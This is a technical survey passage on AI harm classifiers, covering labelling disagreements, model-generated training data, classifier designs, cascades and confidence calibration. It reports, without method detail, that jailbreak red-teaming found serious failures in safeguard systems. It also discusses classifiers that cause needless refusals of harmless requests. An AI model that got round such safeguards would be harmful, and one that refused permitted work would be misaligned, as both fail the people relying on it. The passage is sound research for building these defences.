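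Dialect can also affect labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from missing context that a developer could supply. Annotators' beliefs may also have a small effect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in this dialect as racist, with a correlation of 0.089.

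*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined cultural differences in safety datasets. Only eight of the 1,062 candidate datasets screened recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural region helped predict safety ratings after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. On its own, region explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average. But the researchers estimate that without culturally diverse raters, developers would label roughly 10% of items safe even though people from some cultural backgrounds consider them unsafe.

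Experts with similar training can disagree as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, and in interviews they explained their choices by different clinical priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged.

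*VERA-MH* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 0.77, among clinicians who used its rubric to rate simulated conversations for safety. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence, so broader questions may partly explain the low agreement among the three psychiatrists. The higher figure shows that clinicians can apply this rubric consistently, but they might still disagree about whether it correctly separates safe conversations from unsafe ones.

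### One label or the spread of opinions

Most developers reduce several annotators' opinions to one label, by majority vote or by having someone adjudicate. An operator needs a classifier that enforces its policy, which may differ from the annotators' opinions. If the policy forbids instructions for making nerve agents, an annotator who labels them acceptable because they think such information should be free has given the wrong label. Markov and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels make the model harder to train. Developers also need one correct answer per text to calculate precision and recall in the usual way.

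The argument for keeping individual votes is stronger for categories such as hate and harassment, where harm depends more on how people perceive a text. A majority vote gives the same label to a text that 51 of 100 people find harmful and to one that all 100 find harmful. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in their data judged some responses unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a compromise that erases their actual clinical approaches.

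*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information is lost when ratings are averaged. In the study, 100 people in the US rated the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 then predicted individual ratings of new prompts. Its average error was about 25 points when given examples of the group's average ratings, and about 20 points when given examples of that person's own ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts, so recording those traits is a poor substitute for keeping each annotator's ratings.

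Developers can train the classifier directly on the votes. If six of ten annotators find a text harmful, its training target can be 0.6 instead of 1, which teaches the classifier to give disputed texts middling scores. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. That would protect minorities better but also flag more text that most people find harmless. With little extra work, developers can store the votes next to an adjudicated label and use the label for clear policy violations and the votes for contested categories.

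### Examples and labels from models

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so models now produce much of the training data. According to Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training set.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates training examples from a constitution, which lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes prompts for each topic, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the texts and insert them into known jailbreaks. The texts keep their labels because their meaning doesn't change. The developers also add ordinary harmless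 prompts to reduce false positives.

Developers can ask a language model to write examples of harm that rarely occur in real traffic and take the labels from their instructions, but a label is wrong if the model did not write what they asked for. Markov and colleagues had mixed results with synthetic data in 2022. Their classifier improved when they generated texts for categories with few real examples and had people label them. They also wrote 69,000 examples from templates that paired insults with either a group of people or a random object, such as a blanket. These raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But the classifier got worse when they added twice as much synthetic text as they had real labelled data and took the labels from the instructions without checking them. Language models were much weaker in 2022 than they are today, so unchecked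 labels may now contain fewer errors.

Developers also use large models to label existing texts. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human labellers on 500 items. The two matched on 92% of labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. But even closely related models can disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, and any two disagreed on 10–20% of the responses.

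Combining several models may improve the labels. Choi and colleagues used three models from different developers and kept a text only if at least two chose exactly the same category. Co-authors with banking experience then checked the financial part of the test set, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the models' (kappa 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses). These figures probably overstate the quality of the labels, because the experts were correcting the models' answers instead of labelling from scratch. No medical or legal experts checked the parts in their fields. However, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with symptoms of psychosis, a single model matched human consensus slightly better than a group of models did.

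Model labels can be as consistent as human ones. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models agreed with one another more than crowd workers did when labelling posts about US elections. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the validation study for VERA-MH, reported agreement of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus. But in 4.5% of individual comparisons, GPT-4o gave a milder rating to a response that a clinician considered to have high potential for harm, and these errors matter more for a suicide-risk classifier than the average agreement.

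One model's definition of harm can also carry over into the data used to train another. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier to label the prompts from real users, which were a small part of their training data. Ghosh and colleagues later chose three models to label the responses in Aegis 2.0, partly based on how well the models' answers matched WildGuard's. Agreement between such datasets is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are correct than it would be if people had labelled each dataset independently.

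### Relabelling public datasets

Many developers train on public datasets, whose labels can be poor. *Protect* (2025) found that many labels in the datasets it combined were based on keywords instead of context. The researchers used a larger model to propose corrections and checked samples of them by hand.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuard's dataset that a classifier had scored between 0.35 and 0.65. The new labels matched the originals for only 72% of the prompts. These were the hardest prompts, and the new annotators also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.55, so the mismatch doesn't show that 28% of the dataset is wrong. If about half the prompts were harmful, that kappa would correspond to raw agreement of about 78%, not much higher than the match with the original labels. The annotators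 also wrote a sentence describing each user's goal. A classifier trained to produce this sentence before its verdict clearly outperformed one trained on the verdicts alone, so richer labels can make a small dataset more useful.

Human reviewers can also concentrate on texts that are hard for models to label. When *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* relabelled nine datasets, it accepted a label only if three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 of 32,460 texts, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327. Saakyan and colleagues' results partly support this approach. Models could not reliably imitate raters from different cultures, but trained models could identify texts on which those raters would disagree. The main risk is that all the models make the same mistake, because nobody reviews the texts on which they agree. Developers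 can estimate how common such mistakes are by having people label a random sample of those texts without seeing the models' answers.

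## How a classifier assigns a category

Developers train a classifier by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on its training examples. The four main designs differ mostly in where they keep the category definitions. In some classifiers, the definitions are only implicit in weights learned from thousands of labelled examples. Others receive the definitions as input with every text, which makes each check require more computation but makes the rules easier to change.

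### One output per category

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. For OpenAI's 2022 classifier, Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model, removed that layer and attached eight small networks, called heads, one for each result the classifier reports. The model reads the text once and condenses it into a list of numbers. Each head turns the list into a single number z, and the sigmoid function converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

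score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The heads work independently, so a text can score high on both hate and violence, or low on every category. Markov and colleagues also tried one larger network with eight outputs, but the categories interfered with one another more and the network needed more parameters.

The usual training loss for independent categories is binary cross-entropy, which Zaratiana and colleagues write out for their own guard model, GLiGuard:

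loss = −Σ [y × log(score) + (1 − y) × log(1 − score)]

The sum runs over the categories, and y is 1 if the example is labeled with that category and 0 if not. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss when the category applies and 2.30 when it does not, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

This design is fast and takes little compute because a small model processes the text once. It typically fails by learning the wrong cue, since it is trained only on labeled examples rather than the policy and can pick up anything in them that correlates with the label. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 of OpenAI's training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to flag the phrase even when it appeared alone. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

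To look for more such cues, Markov and colleagues deleted tokens from training texts until the score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. Judging by other moderation tools and keyword lists, about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was mostly reacting to the right words. But if about 2% of a text is enough for a high score, the classifier may make little use of context, which it needs to distinguish a slur from a news report that quotes one.

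Some newer classifiers keep the speed of this design but read the category names as part of the input. GLiGuard's input is a list of labels, each with a marker in front of it, and then the text. The model processes everything in one pass, and the same small network computes a score at each marker. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models its developers compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. Its average F1 on five prompt tests was 0.877, against 0.894 for the best of the larger models, and it processed up to 16 times as much text in the same time. Stepanov and Smechov report that Opir, which has a similar design, typically takes less than 30 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens.

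### A language model that writes its verdict

Llama Guard keeps the ordinary final layer and writes its answer as text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a numbered list of categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI model's, the conversation itself, and the output format. Llama Guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's message safe and the reply unsafe, with the code for criminal planning.

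"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so an operator can also get a score from the probability of the first token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate it from the raw scores z that the model gives the two words:

score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

This score covers the whole list of categories. To score each category separately, Inan and colleagues ran the model once per category with only that category in the instructions, so a list of 14 categories requires 14 runs per text.

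The model also has to learn to use the list of categories, because it could otherwise memorise which texts are harmful and ignore the instructions. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues therefore deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The training set had only about 10,500 exchanges, because the underlying model, Llama 2, already understood most of the language involved.

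A model with 7 billion parameters costs far more to run than a small classifier, and every extra token it writes adds delay. A single word can also change its classification too much. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard a prompt containing only a space, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. The probability fell to 18.2% when the prompt was the single word "unsafe". For Llama Guard 3, the same change lowered the probability from 90.5% to 53.1%, a smaller drop.

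### A model that reads the policy at run time

Llama Guard accepts new category descriptions, but its developers trained it on one policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and texts and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

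At run time, the model receives the policy and the text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The operator chooses the form of the verdict, such as a 0 or 1, the code of the broken rule, or a code with a short explanation. Because the verdict comes at the end of written reasoning, the model has no prediction formula like a classification head's. The operator can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with higher effort being slower but more careful.

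OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to specify which rule applies when two conflict. Human annotators need much the same things from a policy.

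In OpenAI's main test of gpt-oss-safeguard, the model applied several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the 120b version and 43.6% for the 20b version, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies, for instance, a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each one independently would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. On the public test set from OpenAI's 2022 work, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.829.

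According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a policy, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of the company's 2025 launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. The written reasoning can also contain invented content or fail to reflect the policy, so a plausible explanation is not proof that the model applied the rule correctly.

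NVIDIA has since released a much smaller model of this kind, with 4 billion parameters. Stepanov and Smechov write that an operator can run it in a fast mode or have it reason through a custom policy, which takes more computation and can be reserved for the texts that need it.

### A probe on the guarded model's activations

A linear probe avoids running a second model. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function:

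score at token t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)), where z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues built such a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and found that it worked best with activations from every layer.

A probe adds very little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations it uses. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

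Training a probe is difficult because the label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token while the model is still writing. If two exchanges start with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token could not cause a flag. They also gave more weight in the loss to the points where the probe's averaged z was highest:

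loss = Σ weight_t × BCE_t, where weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

BCE_t is the binary cross-entropy at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. Suppose the averaged z is −3, 0 and 3 at three points in an exchange. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.09, because the high value at the end is correct and the low value at the start has little weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.26. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.93. A large penalty makes sense because one confident false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer.

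In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe let fewer harmful answers through than a small separate classifier did, and almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that was three times the size of the small one. Its main weakness was flagging more harmless scientific requests. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers need a new one for each new model, and an outside company that cannot see the activations cannot build one.

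### What the classifier sees

A classifier that receives only the prompt can stop a request before the model does any computation on it, but it cannot take into account how the model would have answered. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that this limitation is the root cause of needless refusals in models that accept images as well as text. Many harmful requests would have led to a refusal or a warning anyway, so blocking them gains nothing.

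A classifier that receives only the response avoids this problem but cannot determine whether "about twice that amount" refers to flour or to a poison. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses alone. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, testers found serious failures about half as often. Computation rose by 50%, because a larger model now had to check the responses too. To limit the added computation, the classifier stores its work on the earlier part of the conversation and processes only the new tokens.

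Showing a classifier the whole exchange creates a different problem, because the prompt can influence its verdict on the response. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuard's test set and replacing every response with a single space. A blank response is harmless, so a classifier that judged only the response should have called all 200 responses safe. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to "safe".

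| Model | After a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The three models were still largely classifying the prompt, and the newest did so most. A blank response is an unusual input, so these figures don't show how often the models would flag a real refusal. But they suggest that an operator should test a response classifier on harmful prompts with harmless answers, because the problem wouldn't show up in a test set where harmful prompts always get harmful answers.

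In 2026, Li and Zhan plotted the activations of an image-and-text model and found that harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate at every layer, whatever the model went on to answer. A classifier meant to detect harmful answers from activations can therefore easily learn to detect harmful requests instead. To prevent this, Li and Zhan labelled the training examples by the answer alone. They report that their method gives similar protection to classifiers that judge the request, with far fewer needless refusals.

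In long conversations, the operator must also decide how much of the history the classifier reads. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained three guard models on lists of the user's messages without the AI model's replies. This cut the input from about 3,200 tokens per conversation to about 170. Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% when the list used hyphens, but fell to 33.6% when it used numbers. Recall fell for the other two models even with the best format for each, from 99.0% to 87.8% for NVIDIA's model and from 75.1% to 24.5% for Llama Guard 3. Such a large effect from list formatting suggests that Qwen3Guard's gain had little to do with leaving out the replies, and an operator could not count on repeating it.

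### Cascades

An operator can combine two classifiers in a cascade, with one that uses little compute followed by one that uses more. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which makes the final decision. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to another check. False negatives matter more because those exchanges never reach the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known harmful examples.

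If checking an exchange costs c1 in the first stage and c2 in the second, and the first stage passes on a share p, then

average cost per exchange = c1 + p × c2

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage model and sent about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more compute was to reduce how much the first stage used.

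The production system described in January 2026 uses a probe as its first stage. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month of testing on live exchanges. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's. The second stage is a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines its result with the probe's:

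z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, z_final is −0.25 and the combined score is 0.44. Combining the probe and classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining those brought a smaller gain. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

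The next table compares four of Anthropic's systems. A serious failure means that a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Passed to second stage | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | – | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | – | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
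| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | About 10% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The production system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. The cascade design explains only part of this reduction. The first cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but moving to a newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3 by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's first classifiers.

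The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on safety. The last three systems had only eight serious failures in total, and Anthropic changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds. The figures support the claim that the cheaper systems were no worse, but they aren't enough to rank the systems reliably.

The first stage of OpenAI's cascades checks only for a topic, such as biology or self-harm. A topic is easier to detect than harm, so this stage can be simple and still miss little. However, it also passes on biologists' ordinary work, which the second stage must be accurate enough to recognize as harmless. OpenAI sometimes runs this second check in the background while the user reads the answer. This avoids a delay, but some harmful text may appear before the system can block it.

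### Taking on a changed category

Operators often need to change a category, for instance when a new drug appears or a rule turns out to block legitimate work. The classifier's design determines what they have to modify to do this.

| Design | What the operator changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One output per category | The labels, then the model's weights | Needs many new examples |
| Small model that reads label names | The list of labels in the input | A name conveys little about where harm begins |
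| Llama Guard | The category descriptions, with a few examples if needed | Old training still influences the verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The policy text | Every check is slow and costly |
| Probe | The labels, then the probe's weights | Needs retraining for each guarded model too |

Editing a category's description takes minutes but may not change the verdicts much. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's 2022 dataset, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category helped more, raising the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. The test measured only whether a text was harmful under any category, so it gives little evidence of how well the model would apply one new rule.

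A classifier can also be trained further, which takes fewer examples if it has already learned a similar task. Llama Guard trained on only 20% of ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot prompts, matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. The small models that read label names are less certain to adapt. Operators can select and combine the labels GLiGuard was trained on without retraining it, but Zaratiana and colleagues do not claim the same for new labels.

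A model that reads a full policy can adapt fastest. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Writing a good policy still takes time under any design, and an operator has to test it before relying on it. Even with a policy-reading model, Anthropic would have had to consult experts and rewrite its biology rules in 2026.

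In a cascade, the first stage can cancel out this advantage. If it detects only biology and self-harm, adding a rule about financial fraud to the second stage will have almost no effect, because few fraud exchanges will reach it. The operator has to retrain the first stage as well, or send all traffic to the slower model until the new first stage is ready.

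## How confidence is computed, reported and turned into a decision

Most harm classifiers give a score between 0 and 1. For most of the guard models that researchers have measured, this score doesn't match the actual probability that the text is harmful, usually because the model is overconfident. Text scored 0.9, for example, may be harmful less than 90% of the time. An operator therefore has to know what a score means before choosing the threshold for acting on it.

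### Where the number comes from

A classifier with one output per category applies the sigmoid function to each raw output z. A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" compares the raw scores of the two words, which amounts to applying the same function to the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

If "unsafe" is ahead by 3, the score is 0.95.

Some software uses the highest category score as the overall score. Mozilla.ai's page on *DuoGuard*, a small guard model with 12 categories, describes this method, with a default threshold of 0.5 for every category. A text that scores 0.4 in three categories gets 0.4 overall and passes. If the three scores were accurate and independent, the chance that at least one of those categories applied would be 78%.

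Confidence is harder to obtain from a reasoning classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes an argument before its verdict. The verdict usually follows from the argument's conclusion, so the probability of the verdict token may mostly reflect how well the verdict fits the argument rather than whether the argument is right. Some providers also hide token probabilities. Hu (2026) could not obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderation models.

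An operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 1 to 10. The answer is generated text, and no formula ties it to the model's internal probabilities. Hu collected both stated confidence and token probabilities from six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. For all six, the stated confidence was closer to the share of verdicts that were correct. But the token probabilities were better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, which matters more for choosing what to review. *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a way to estimate risk early in an answer, argues that a model's own risk estimates are unstable. A 10-point scale is also too coarse for rare harms, where an operator may need to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

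Hu also asked each model five times and counted how often the verdicts agreed. For every model, this was worse than token probabilities at picking out errors, and it requires five times as many model calls.

### What services report

Developers who use a commercial service see only what the provider chooses to return, and providers have made different choices.

| Service or model | What it returns | What that measures |
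|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | A score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories | Confidence |
| Microsoft's Azure services | A severity from 0 to 7, or one of four levels | Severity |
| Google's cloud service for Gemini | Separate probability and severity ratings for each category | Both |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | A band from none to high for each category | Confidence |
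| Llama Guard | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Neither, unless the operator reads the token probabilities |
| A refusal or fallback notice | At most a general reason | Neither |

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a category score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. It does not state that a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability that the input contains such content. Mozilla.ai's page on the same service, *OpenAI Moderation*, calls the scores "calibrated", a stronger claim than OpenAI makes in its guide.

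The flags do not all use a cut-off of 0.5 either. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence at 0.86 but not for graphic violence at 0.38. The two examples may come from different versions of the model, but they suggest that each category has its own cut-off.

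A score of 0 can mislead, because it may mean that the classifier did not check for that category. Several of OpenAI's categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text, and the service returns 0 for them when a developer sends an image alone.

Microsoft's number measures severity. Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content, so a level of 6 doesn't indicate how sure the classifier is. On the four-level scale, Microsoft assigns "low" self-harm severity to a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Blocking that message could do harm even if the classifier has rated it correctly.

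The names of the settings are easy to misread. In Microsoft's system, the operator sets the lowest severity to flag, so "low" flags the most content and "high" flags only the most severe, although Microsoft's table describes "low" as the least restrictive setting. Amazon's setting is a filter strength, so "high" blocks even content classified as harmful with low confidence. An operator who moved from Microsoft's service to Amazon's and kept the setting on "high" would block far more content.

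Software that puts several services behind one interface can hide the difference between severity and confidence. The Mozilla.ai tool described in *Azure Content Safety* divides Microsoft's severity by 7 and reports the result as a score. A severity of 2 becomes 0.29, which looks like a 29% chance of harm but may reflect high confidence that the content is mildly harmful.

Operators need both confidence and severity to rank messages. A classifier might be 95% sure that one message contains a mild insult and 5% sure that another contains working instructions for a nerve agent. Sorting by confidence alone would put the insult first, but sorting by severity alone would put every possible nerve agent case, however unlikely, ahead of every certain case of harassment.

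### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict, whether "harmful" or "harmless", so a harm score of 0.05 is a "harmless" verdict with 95% confidence.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into groups, or bins, by confidence, typically ten of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

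ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. For 1,000 verdicts in two bins:

| Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.13, or 13%. Confidence is above accuracy in both bins, so this classifier is overconfident.

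A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a program that gives every text a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The average can also hide opposite problems in harmful and harmless texts. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE (12.7%), yet it missed 54% of harmful texts and had an ECE of 31% on them. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything, so its ECE was only 3% on harmful texts but 73% on harmless ones, where it was overconfident.

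Two other measures don't use bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same as the binary cross-entropy used in training, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A harmful text with a score of 0.1 adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 2.3 to the NLL total. If the score is 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.0, but the NLL penalty triples to 6.9.

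### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement in 2024, testing nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Every model's average ECE was above 10%, which they treat as poor. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% for prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% for responses. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard itself gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

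Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak attempts by model, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9% for one model to 37% for another, though some groups were small. An operator who replaces the main model may therefore alter the classifier's calibration without changing the classifier itself.

Some calibration error comes from underconfidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Although WildGuard was mostly right about the jailbreaks, a high threshold would have let many of them through.

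Newer guard models are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven test sets. The table shows six.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |

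Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on both measures. Its ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its NLL is more than three times as high, which suggests that it makes mistakes with confidence so close to certainty that no reasonable threshold can catch them.

Averages also hide large differences between test sets. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3% on one set of responses and 24% on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It was 27% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, though part of that is probably a difference in definitions. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which matches OpenAI's labels less well than loose mode. Confident predictions that disagree with the labels raise ECE, even when they correctly follow the classifier's own policy.

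LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, and it computes its score differently. Ordinary guard models read the text and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe:

score = sigmoid(log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe))

The method is meant to make the model account for the whole text, so that one alarming phrase doesn't decide the verdict. In its standard setting it takes six passes over the text, three for each assumption. Lek and colleagues also ran the same weights as an ordinary guard that writes out its verdict, and the new method had better F1 on all five test sets they reported. They did not report calibration for that comparison, so the lower ECE could also come from the underlying model or the training data.

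Hu's results for guard models are similar. On six of the seven benchmarks, four guards had average ECEs between 8% and 18%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Hu's models are small and most date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the classifiers the largest companies run today. Those companies publish little about calibration.

One possible cause of the overconfidence is how developers train chat models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and that training on human ratings of answers may make a language model's probabilities less reliable. Many guard models start from models trained this way.

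### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. The operator divides the raw score by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z / T))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 3, a z of 3 gives 0.73 instead of 0.95. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on a set of labelled texts. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does every verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Verdicts at other thresholds can change, since a score of 0.005 may rise to 0.15.

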